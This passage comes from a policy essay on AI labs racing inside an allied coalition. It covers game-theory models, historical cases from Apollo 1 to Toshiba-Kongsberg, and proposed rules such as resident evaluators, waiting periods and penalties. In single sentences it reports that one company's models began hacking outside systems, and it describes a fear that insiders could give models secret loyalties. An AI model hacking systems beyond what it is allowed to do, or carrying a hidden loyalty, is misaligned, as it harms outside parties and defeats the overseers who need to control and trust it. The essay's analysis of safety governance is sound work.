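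A lab's best choice can also depend on what it expects its ally to do. It doesn't in the four cases above, where each lab has one best choice whatever the other does. But suppose there is no adversary, one fast lab creates a 10% chance of disaster, and a second adds no further risk. If its ally is careful, a lab gets 50 by being careful and 43 by going fast. If its ally is fast, it gets 7 by being careful and 25 by going fast. In this game, known as a stag hunt, each lab does best by matching the other, so it should be careful only if it is more than 72% sure that its ally will be.

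The racing game that Fernández Domingos and Han tested has the same structure if players can choose only between always safe and always unsafe play. Both patterns are stable when the maximum risk of a setback is between about 51.5% and 92.1%. Two of their three groups were in that range, with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, so the best choice for a player in those groups would have depended on what the rival was likely to do.

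A choice between careful and fast also leaves out the speeds in between. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival six months behind to a similar model. Without the rival, the best common rule for the leading country's labs has them use 0.06% of their computing power for capability research. With the rival, the share that best limits both worldwide danger and delay is 2.5%. The labs could keep their lead by using only 0.85%, but the chance of catastrophe would then be 72%. The rival therefore justifies some extra speed, but 2.5% is still only a twentieth of the 50% the labs use when racing.

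The adversary in the two-lab game never causes a disaster itself, which makes careful behaviour look safer than it may be. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe under that best rule is 57%, and more than half of it comes from the foreign rival. Capping the leading country's monthly risk lowers the danger from that country's own AI, considered alone, from 75% to 65%, but raises the danger to the world from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader late in the race, when AI is most dangerous and the rival can catch up.

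The most important omission is harm to outsiders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many AI harms fall on third parties, which gives companies too little reason to prevent them. Repeated play and monitoring can help two labs keep to a standard they both prefer, but when both want to move fast, that standard may be far too low to protect everyone else.

When shortcuts help, having two fast labs instead of two careful ones reduces the chance of defeat from 50% to 18% but adds a 10% chance of disaster. A citizen of an allied country who gets no share of the prize should want this only if a disaster would be less than 3.2 times as bad as defeat. The labs, which also hope for the prize, want it until a disaster is 4.3 times as bad as defeat. People in a neutral country who would lose nothing if the coalition were defeated should never want it, but no player in the game needs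 their consent.

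## What past alliances and state programmes show

States and companies worked under threat from dangerous rivals long before AI, and investigators examined some of their failures closely. Four cases from the Second World War and the Cold War offer a rough check on the models. The account of each case covers how serious the outside threat was, who skimped on safety or broke a promise, what investigators found, and whether the threat led them to do it.

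### Apollo 1 and the race to the Moon

The United States began racing the Soviet Union to the Moon in 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal of landing there before the end of the decade. Losing the race would have embarrassed the country but not endangered it.

On 27 January 1967 three astronauts were rehearsing a launch when fire broke out in their cabin, which NASA had filled with pure oxygen. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inwards, the pressure of the hot gas held it shut. Rescuers needed about five minutes to remove it, and by then all three men were dead.

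NASA and its contractor, North American Aviation, had not classed the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical teams were standing by. *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, attributes this to "overconfidence and complacency". Earlier spacecraft had used pure oxygen without trouble, and NASA thought it had removed everything that could start a fire. Engineers had chosen even the slow hatch for safety, because they feared a quick one might open by accident in space.

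Most of what led to the Apollo 1 fire was not corner-cutting, because NASA did not see the danger and so was not trading safety for speed. The Air Force also missed the danger. Within days, a fire in a pure-oxygen chamber at one of its bases in Texas killed two airmen.

But the schedule played some part. NASA's head, James Webb, told the senators that the redesigned spacecraft drew partly on knowledge NASA had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was removing flammable material from the cabin, which the committee considered the most important improvement. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history reproduced by Apollo Explorer, responds to the charge that NASA put speed above safety. It says that schedules were not the whole story, which seems fair but implies that they were part of it.

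NASA also knew that its contractor was in trouble. Thirteen months before the fire, Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, had reviewed North American's work on the spacecraft and on one stage of the Moon rocket. The *Phillips Report* (Phillips, 1965) found that the first spacecraft meant for a crew was more than a year late and that the estimated cost of the rocket stages had more than tripled. NASA's inspectors kept catching faults that the company's inspectors had missed, and the company was shipping hardware with thousands of hours of work left to do. Phillips also complained of "delayed and compromised" test programmes. His superior, George Mueller, told the company that NASA had already dropped seven spacecraft from the plan, some of them test models, to limit costs and delays.

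Poor work at North American caused delays because people had to redo it, even though corner-cutting is supposed to save time. Phillips blamed weak management and thought the company could do a better job with fewer staff.

NASA's witnesses told the senators that these problems had nothing to do with the fire. Two committee members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, pointed out that the spacecraft that burned had been on the production line during Phillips's review, and that investigators never determined what started the fire. The two senators did not claim that the problems caused it, and the evidence does not establish that they did. They also suspected that the company had felt irreplaceable once it had the contract. According to Time, Phillips later testified that NASA had considered taking some of the work away in late 1965. But his report recommended going ahead with a planned incentive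 contract for the spacecraft. A customer with a deadline is reluctant to change suppliers, which fits the argument that a race makes a fast competitor hard to punish.

On 3 February, after the Apollo 1 fire, NASA postponed all crewed flights indefinitely but let uncrewed ones continue, according to a chronology published by Apollo Explorer. It fitted a quick-opening hatch, restricted flammable materials, and set up a flight safety office independent of the managers who ran the flights. The next crew flew in October 1968, 20 months after the date planned for Apollo 1. The Senate committee found no fault with the delay, even though it expected the delay to reduce the chance of meeting Kennedy's deadline and NASA's cost estimate had risen by $472 million. Brooke and Percy added that a landing in the 1970s would be no disaster, though NASA still met the deadline by landing in July 1969.

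The halt is good evidence that a government can put safety first in the middle of a race, but weaker evidence about a race that people believe they must win to survive. NASA was also lucky that its rival paused too. A Soviet cosmonaut died in April 1967 when his parachute failed, and the Soviet Union, like NASA, did not fly another crew until October 1968.

### Stricter submarine safety after Thresher

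The submarine USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. The Cuban missile crisis had ended less than six months earlier, so the threat was about as serious as it ever was during the Cold War.

The Navy later called its quality assurance before Thresher sank "inadequate", according to The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013). During Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of about 3,000 pipe joints, and only when testing would not delay the ship. About 14% of the tested joints were substandard. If the rest were no better, Thresher went back to sea with some 400 bad joints. Naval investigators thought a burst joint was the most likely cause of the sinking, though nobody could prove it. Limiting a useful test to save time looks like corner-cutting,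 but it is unclear whether fear of the Soviet Union set the timetable or whether shipyards usually worked that way.

After the loss, the Navy accepted a less capable fleet for the sake of safety. It immediately limited how deep every submarine could dive, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA). Within two months it had created SUBSAFE, a programme that Eccles (2013) says in *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* is meant to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover from a flood.

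According to NAVSEA, SUBSAFE certification covers safety-critical submarine parts from design and materials through fabrication. The programme also requires strict control of materials and documentation, so that an inspector can check a weld years later without having watched anyone make it. The Navy spent a decade studying methods before it issued its certification manual in 1974.

NAVSEA reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963, and has lost one since. The USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 for unknown reasons, was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. The comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect, because submarines were already getting safer. Only three of the 16 losses came after 1945, or about one every six years. Even at that rate, the Navy would have lost about ten more by now.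 Better technology must explain some of the difference, but it is still impressive that the Navy has not lost a certified submarine in more than 60 years.

Scorpion also shows the limits of the Navy's caution. Five years after SUBSAFE began, the Navy was still sending uncertified submarines to sea.

The Thresher case supports the argument that a threat can encourage safety when carelessness helps the adversary. When a submarine sinks by accident, the adversary benefits and the Navy loses its own ship and sailors. Both labs in the two-lab game stay careful under these conditions. But the Navy was not racing an ally to put submarines to sea, and it could order every shipyard to follow the same rules, whereas a coalition of competing labs first has to get its members to agree.

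### Toshiba, Kongsberg and a shared export ban

From 1950 the United States and its allies kept militarily useful technology from communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement". Members decided unanimously what to ban, each government policed its own companies, and members faced no penalty for ignoring the rules.

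Such an arrangement could put honest participants at a disadvantage. In 1976 an American toolmaker, Cyril Bath, asked to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. France had already allowed exports of similar machines without asking CoCom, but it never admitted this, so CoCom rejected the American company's request.

A far more serious breach began in 1980. A spy ring had told the Soviet Union that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by the noise of their propellers, so Soviet buyers looked for machines that could cut quieter propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation, agreed to sell them four for $17.4 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled them. CoCom banned such sales if the machines could move along three or more independent axes. These had nine, but the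 companies told their governments that the machines had two and were going to a civilian plant in Leningrad, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Toshiba Machine later sold four more machines, with five axes, for $10.7 million.

A lawyer who investigated for Toshiba said that people at the top of Toshiba Machine had knowingly authorised the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Kongsberg may have been desperate for business, since it had narrowly avoided bankruptcy several times, according to The Spectator (1987). Other companies were also involved. Norwegian police found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold 140 controllers to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984, mostly through companies in other European countries, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

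Japanese and American officials gave different accounts of how the deal came to light. Japanese officials said that the Moscow manager of Wako Koeki, the small trading firm that had introduced the buyers to Toshiba Machine, threatened to expose the deal unless someone paid him. Nobody paid, and in December 1985 he allegedly wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had uncovered the deal from a series of clues.

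The Japanese government did not want to believe the allegations. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer who worked on the affair, records that Tokyo denied them in early to mid-1986, again that December based on information from Toshiba, and again in early 1987. The government admitted the breach only after the American press had the story. The Christian Science Monitor pointed out that Japan's export controls were run by a trade ministry whose main job was to promote exports. Norway, which owned the other company involved, began a serious investigation sooner.

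Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more in sales. Police arrested two employees, and senior executives resigned at both Toshiba Machine and its parent. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and prosecuted its manager.

The eight machines brought in $28 million, compared with that $100 million. On those figures alone, the sales were worth making if Toshiba Machine put its chance of getting caught below about 28%. The alliance lost far more. Pentagon officials expected to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to restore the American advantage, and other estimates run from $1 billion to $100 billion. These estimates are all doubtful, partly because the Soviet Union was also improving its submarines on its own. Toshiba argued that the Soviets already had similar French equipment, according to the Los Angeles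 Times' *Toshiba*. But even the lowest estimate is more than 35 times what Toshiba Machine earned.

Fear of the Soviet Union neither caused the sales nor prevented them. This counts against expecting members to follow the rules when breaking them helps the adversary. In the two-lab game, each lab suffers heavily if the coalition loses. But Toshiba Machine bore almost none of the damage it did to the US Navy, so it had little reason to care. A lab that sold restricted model weights, or saved money by guarding them badly, could be in much the same position.

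The affair also supports the argument that allies are reluctant to punish each other when they need each other against an adversary. Wrubel writes that before 1987 the United States overlooked its allies' evasions because it feared that pressing them could destroy CoCom. When Congress proposed sanctions, the Reagan administration objected that allies might become less willing to cooperate, and large American companies that relied on Toshiba's products lobbied against them. Congress passed sanctions anyway in August 1988. They barred the American government from buying from four companies, including both parent companies, for three years (National Archives). But the ban on imports covered only Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company (Federal Register, 1996).

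Exposure made the controls stricter. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence to five years and promised to double its export-screening staff. In January 1988 CoCom's members agreed to ban fewer products and police the rest harder, as Lachica and Browning (1988) reported in *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. A lawyer for Toshiba told the reporters that Europeans used to argue against controls by saying that "Japan sells the stuff anyway", and could no longer do so. Labs whose safety promises depend on what their rivals do could make the same excuse. Publicity and anger in Congress probably explain the reforms better than the Soviet threat does, since relations with Moscow were improving by then.

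### Britain, America and the atomic bomb

Britain and the United States fell out over the atomic bomb while fighting Germany together. In 1941 British scientists were ahead, and Britain was unenthusiastic when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell trusted the Americans but was "very much averse to putting myself completely at" the mercy of any neighbour who had the bomb. A year later the positions had reversed, and Britain did not have the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, as Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

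Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in 1942 to share everything, but they did not write it down. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), this let the Americans in charge of the project be ignorant of the agreement, or pretend to be. General Leslie Groves, who took over that September, disliked the British and kept nearly everything from them, according to a comment by his biographer, Robert Norris, on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*. So the Americans shut out the British for about eleven months, while the Allies feared that Germany might get the bomb first.

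The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) ended the standoff that August. It called the bomb vital to the allies' "common safety" and said that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources. Each country promised not to use the weapon against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. In return, Churchill agreed to let the American president decide what share Britain got of any industrial benefits after the war, according to the text in the State Department's archives. The clause suggests that Washington had been worrying about who would profit from atomic energy once Germany was beaten.

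Cooperation ended soon after the war. In 1944 Roosevelt had promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue in peacetime, but he told nobody in his government. In August 1946 Congress made it a crime, punishable by death, to pass on restricted atomic information, with no exception for Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Five months later Britain secretly began work on its own bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said the country could not accept an American monopoly.

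The adversary brought the allies together in 1943, as the group cohesion effect predicts, but only after one of them had given up its claim to the spoils. The experiments on allies who must later divide a prize are consistent with this. A greater threat did not always help. Britain pressed for complete collaboration when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, but a few months later the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had spied for Moscow, ended any chance of it. Full cooperation came only in 1958, after the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik had frightened Washington.

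Groves's secrecy broke a promise to share information with an ally. Because that promise did not cover precautions, the quarrel offers little direct evidence about safety. It does support the argument that allies use secrecy against one another as well as against the enemy, and Britain responded as Snyder's theory predicts a country that fears abandonment would. An allied government cut off from American AI might also start a hurried project of its own.

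### How far the cases carry over to AI

| Case | Outside threat | What people did | Part the threat played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1 | Loss of prestige | Missed a serious danger, put off some safety improvements, then halted for 20 months | Set the deadline, but complacency mattered more |
| Thresher and SUBSAFE | Possible nuclear war | Limited tests before the loss, then made the rules much stricter | Did not prevent stricter rules, and gave the Navy another reason for them |
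| Toshiba-Kongsberg | Possible nuclear war, but remote for the companies | Lied to get round a shared ban | Did not cause the sales, but made allies slow to punish |
| Atomic cooperation | A German bomb, then a Soviet one | Withheld information from an ally | Restored cooperation in 1943, but could not keep it going |

The record does not show, in any of the four cases, that fear of the adversary was the main reason for a broken promise, though Apollo comes closest. Four cases cannot settle much, especially as all are well known and involve the United States. Three became famous because something went wrong and the public found out, so the sample leaves out shortcuts that did no visible harm and programmes that stayed careful throughout. It also lacks a comparison group of programmes without a rival. The Air Force fire in Texas is a small exception, and it suggests that NASA might have made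 the same mistake without a Moon race.

No case combines all the features of an AI coalition either. Apollo and Thresher concern safety, but within one country. CoCom and the atomic partnership were real alliances, but their members made promises about exports and information rather than safety. The A400M and ITER are closer to a joint AI project, though ITER had no adversary.

The most important difference is that the failures of Apollo 1 and Thresher were local and visible. They killed only the people aboard, everyone knew about them within hours or days, and engineers could stop, find the faults and try again. An AI system might do damage in many countries at once, or long before anyone noticed. Labs may also have less time for repairs, since NASA's 20-month halt was longer than the lead Amodei thinks American labs have over Chinese ones.

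A skipped AI safety test would probably be harder to detect than a launch-pad fire. As with the Toshiba Machine sale, the paperwork would be in order and nothing would visibly break. Japan's allies took nearly five years to learn of that sale, and they may have found out only because a man in Moscow was not paid.

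## Coalition rules that could reduce corner-cutting

Toshiba Machine broke the export ban because the sale paid well and nobody seemed likely to notice. Rules for an AI coalition can address either reason, by reducing what a lab gains from finishing first or by making a skipped test easier to discover and punish. Most of these rules have drawbacks for the coalition, such as slower progress or the loss of a useful check on its own power.

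### Merging the labs

A coalition could end the race between its labs by merging them into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, compares a single Western project with several. They think it is very unclear which would be better, but their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power.

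A merger would probably reduce racing between Western labs, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project could still race each other, and governments could limit racing without a merger by regulating separate labs. A merger would also end some useful rivalry. Competing labs look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

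The adapted version of Stafford and colleagues' model roughly suggests that a merger would help more when labs are hostile to each other. With an adversary in the race, merging three hostile labs would lower the highest chance of disaster they would accept from 67% to 40%, while merging three friendly labs would lower it only from 43% to 40%. But hostile labs would presumably be the hardest to merge.

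A merger could make the race with China more or less intense. Pooling the West's chips should speed up the Western project, and a longer lead would give it more time to pause for tests. But China might merge its own labs in response, and might do so more efficiently. For example, if the United States leads by nine months, and pooling speeds up its project by four months but extra bureaucracy delays it by one, its lead grows to twelve months. If pooling then speeds up China's project by three months, the lead is back to nine. Hadshar and Davidson also worry that China might try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if the merger was partly meant to beat China, leaders might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a longer lead.

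The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but thieves would have more reason to attack it and might start earlier.

Hadshar and Davidson mainly worry that a project without competitors could misuse its power. Few outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have little commercial reason to share its best models. A small group inside could more easily give the models secret loyalties and, in an extreme case, seize permanent control of the country. Designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, or forbidding the project to lobby politicians. Hadshar and Davidson doubt these safeguards would be robust, because a powerful project can reverse a policy more easily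 than a company can ignore its competitors.

The same problem affects safety tests. Merging rival labs removes a motive for skipping tests, but it also removes some of the few organisations that can recognise a weak one. Allied governments with their own votes and inspectors could partly replace those rivals. Under MacAskill's plan, however, the United States would handle day-to-day management, which includes deciding whether to cut a test short.

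### Sharing the prize

Labs could also stay separate and pool part of their returns. In the two-lab game without an adversary, the faster lab takes 70% of the prize, and being fast no longer benefits a lab once that share falls to about 63%. If the labs put 35% of the prize into a common fund and split the fund equally, the faster lab gets 63% in total, which is just low enough to remove the incentive to rush. Pooling does not work when shortcuts greatly improve the coalition's chance of beating an adversary, because each lab then has a reason to rush even if the prize is split equally.

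Labs that share their returns may also put less effort into useful work. Suppose a lab can spend $10 billion on research that would bring in $16 billion. If it and one other lab pool 35% of their returns and split the pool equally, it keeps $13.2 billion of that and goes ahead. If they pool everything, it keeps $8 billion and drops the research. With five labs pooling half, it keeps $9.6 billion and drops it too. A coalition might welcome less effort on racing, but it cannot easily discourage racing without also discouraging useful work. The leading lab would also have the least reason to join, like the people in Herbst and colleagues' experiment who put in more effort than average and preferred to compete alone.

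Guaranteed access would instead reduce how much a lab loses by coming second. The lab that built the best model would have to let the others use it at a fixed price, so the others would still have something to sell. In the three-lab model, lower enmity greatly reduces the risk that labs would accept, although the presence of an adversary cuts that benefit by about half.

The winner could run the model on its own servers and answer the other labs' requests, which would avoid creating more copies of the weights that could be stolen. But a lab with a decisive lead would be tempted to give its rivals an older model or make them wait in a long queue. If the others expected that, they would race as hard as before. To rely on this access, they would need a contract that a government was willing to enforce against the world's most powerful AI company.

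### Evaluators inside the labs

The first step of Amodei's September 2026 plan, putting outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, would increase the chance that someone discovers a shortcut. The evaluators would examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished products, so the lab would find it harder to hide problems before an inspection. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and in November Amodei proposed making them compulsory for all frontier companies.

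Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that they have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The two-lab game supports him, since even perfect detection changes nothing if there is no penalty. With penalties but no adversary, deterring the first shortcut takes a penalty of about 13 if inspectors catch half of all shortcuts and about 7 if they catch 90%.

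Exposure can bring its own penalty, however. Customers or staff may leave a lab that breaks its word, and a government may give its next contract to another lab. Evaluators could also help labs that have promised to match each other's precautions, since such promises work only if each lab notices the other's lapses quickly. Reporting a lapse could backfire, though, if a rival responded by cutting its own tests.

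Evaluators also need to be independent of the labs they check. An evaluator that a lab chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. A coalition could instead charge every lab a fee and assign the evaluators itself, preferably in teams from several countries, so that no ally has to rely on the US government's summary of the results.

Internal safety teams are in a weaker position because executives can overrule them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

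### The White House Accord

On the same day, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

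The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
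| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Nobody can force the companies to keep these promises. Trump calls the accord "morally binding" and says AI companies should police themselves. The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, can embarrass a company that misses a deadline, but the accord gives it no power to fine the company. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and still be keeping its promise months later without a completed audit. Because the auditors report to the company's own board, the government may never see what they find.

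The accord should still make some corner-cutting easier to identify, because it replaces vague good intentions with written promises. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will clearly have broken a promise. Catching a company that hires a lenient auditor or sets itself low standards will be much harder.

The government may go further. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. It has asked the president's science advisers to report on the risks, including how developers control their models and who is accountable for them. The accord allows that laws might eventually make sense. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies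 were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

For an allied coalition, the accord's biggest gap is that it covers only American companies, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it. Labs in allied countries such as France and Japan have made no commitments under it, though this does limited damage while American labs lead the field. No allied government is a party to the accord either, so a country that depends on American models cannot use it to demand an audit or to object when a company lowers its standards.

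### Speed limits on AI that improves AI

Most of these measures concern how carefully labs work, but Amodei also wants to limit how fast they can go. In the second step of his September plan, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that both sides were complying.

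His outline for American legislation, published in November, is more specific. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the models, and the government could block any release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. A lab would have to wait the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait substantially.

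The wait would reduce one incentive to cut corners. A lab that uses its new model for research may be able to turn a short lead into a long one, so if it spends three weeks on testing, it can lose three weeks of faster research. If it has to wait 60 days anyway, it can run the tests during that time without losing any more research time. The rule would do less to stop labs from skipping tests that delay a commercial launch, since those tests would still cost them sales. Labs might also avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps, none of which counted as significant.

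Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response for the AI Futures Project, estimates that even if the rule applied to every small improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. Lifland supports the wait but would make it longer, and he has more confidence in capping the computing power that labs may use for AI research.

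Lifland estimates that Anthropic's own voluntary 14-day wait would postpone the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if runaway self-improvement still required six more generations of Claude, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total 84 days. Six 90-day waits would total about a year and a half. The actual delay would be shorter, because labs could keep working with their older models during each wait.

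Amodei thinks American labs have a lead of 6 to 12 months at most, so a two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of it. A coalition could probably give up that much of its lead, especially if export controls also slowed China. A wait long enough to satisfy Häggström would probably require China to slow down too.

Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block models, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still so poor. Inside a coalition, those calls would be most contentious when the model belonged to a member's national champion.

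### Would the rules protect the leading labs?

Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. A company as large as Anthropic can pay for assessments, licensed testers and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. If the rules kept newcomers out, the leading labs would face less competition and could charge more.

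Like Sacks, Karpf distrusts Amodei, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks that the industry needs outside regulation and that Amodei's moral concerns can never fully match his financial interests. He notes that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. On this view, Amodei's rules risk being too weak, so an answer to Sacks will not satisfy Karpf.

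Parts of the plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company could obey every rule and still lose in court if it had been careless. Companies that try to capture regulators usually ask for a single lenient rulebook that shields them from lawsuits. The waiting period would also mainly restrict whichever lab had the most capable model, which may well be Anthropic.

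The criticism is stronger against the compulsory assessments and evaluators, because their cost does not fall in proportion to a lab's size. Lawmakers could exempt developers that are far from the frontier. A well-funded newcomer that caught up would still pay the full cost, but it would also pose the same dangers as the established labs.

### What competition law allows

Labs that agree with each other to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay new products can look like a cartel's agreement to limit supply. It could also be just as profitable, since labs would save on training while subscribers kept paying for older models.

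In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. They argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Companies can publicly support the same idea without having agreed to anything, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. Even so, a cautious company lawyer would now probably advise against attending a meeting about slowing down.

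AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the AI task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. He questioned whether companies that ask for both more regulation and exemptions are sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

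The two requests are compatible, though. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma wants a rule that binds its rivals as well as itself, and may not mind whether that rule is a law or an agreement. It might also welcome the higher profits that come with less competition, so its motives could easily be mixed.

Joint safety work may not need a broad antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the competition lawyer Miller argues that several existing legal routes leave labs more room for such work than the debate suggests. Other lawyers and economists are less sure, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks whether existing law is enough or agencies need to give clearer guidance.

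The legal risk probably depends on what the labs want to agree on. Warning one another about a dangerous fault should do customers little harm. Setting common release dates or pooling profits is much closer to what cartels do, so the agreements that most reduce the temptation to race may also carry the greatest legal risk. Congress could limit any antitrust exemption to named tests and delays, make it expire after a year or two, and require an official to attend the talks.

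Governments can largely avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the same rule on each lab separately, because a company that obeys a law has not made a deal with its competitors. The compulsory wait in Amodei's November outline would work this way. This approach matters even more in a coalition of several countries, since an American antitrust exemption would not protect a lab from competition authorities in Europe or Japan.

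### Penalties that members would be willing to use

A coalition that fears its adversary may not dare to suspend its best lab. In the earlier example, a lab that saw only a 30% chance of enforcement skipped a test to save a month, despite the threat of a three-month suspension.

Suppose the coalition instead moves 20% of the lab's computing power to more careful labs for ten months. If the lab's progress is proportional to its computing power, it loses two months of work instead of three. But the chips stay in use, so members lose much less by enforcing the penalty. If inspectors catch 80% of shortcuts, as before, and the lab now expects enforcement with 90% probability, it would lose an average of 1.4 months by skipping the test, so it runs the test.

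The careful labs would also gain from reporting a careless one, which should make shortcuts easier to discover. They might make false accusations for the same reason, so an independent body would have to investigate before any lab lost chips. The bigger difficulty is that a coalition can reallocate only the computing power it controls, which might be most of the total in a joint project. But if labs own or rent their data centres, governments can withhold only what they supply, such as time on public supercomputers.

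A second supplier also makes it easier to punish the first, but keeping two labs close to the frontier costs money, and the two will compete. A buyer could split the contract to make rushing less rewarding, and could also reserve part of the second lab's payment for checking the first lab's tests. The labs would then compete to find faults as well as to finish first.

Allied governments could also allow AI systems into their markets only after independent testers had verified that the systems were safe. A lab that skipped its tests would lose sales but could continue its research, so the penalty would do little to help the adversary. This rule also suits smaller members because each ally can decide what to admit to its own market, whereas under MacAskill's plan Washington could veto a penalty against an American contractor. Hadshar and Davidson similarly suggest that companies might meet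 very high security standards if the American government required them to, because so much money would be at stake.

Restricting market access would not stop a lab from skipping tests on a system it used only for its own research, and such systems may become the most dangerous ones. The US government might also regard the tests as a trade barrier and retaliate, with some justification if European testers were stricter with American labs than with European ones. Members could reduce this risk by accepting one another's test results and letting an agency outside their trade ministries issue the certificates.

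### Lowering the threat from China

All these rules are easier to keep when members fear the adversary less. In the two-lab game where shortcuts help the coalition, suppose an agreement with China reduced the harm of defeat from 100 to 20, perhaps because each side had credibly promised not to use a lead to dominate the other. The gain from being the first to take shortcuts would fall from 33 to about 16. Each lab would still be tempted to skip tests, but both would now prefer that neither did, so they would have a reason to support common rules instead of lobbying against them. If inspectors caught half of all shortcuts, a penalty of 32 would deter the first one, compared with 66 before.

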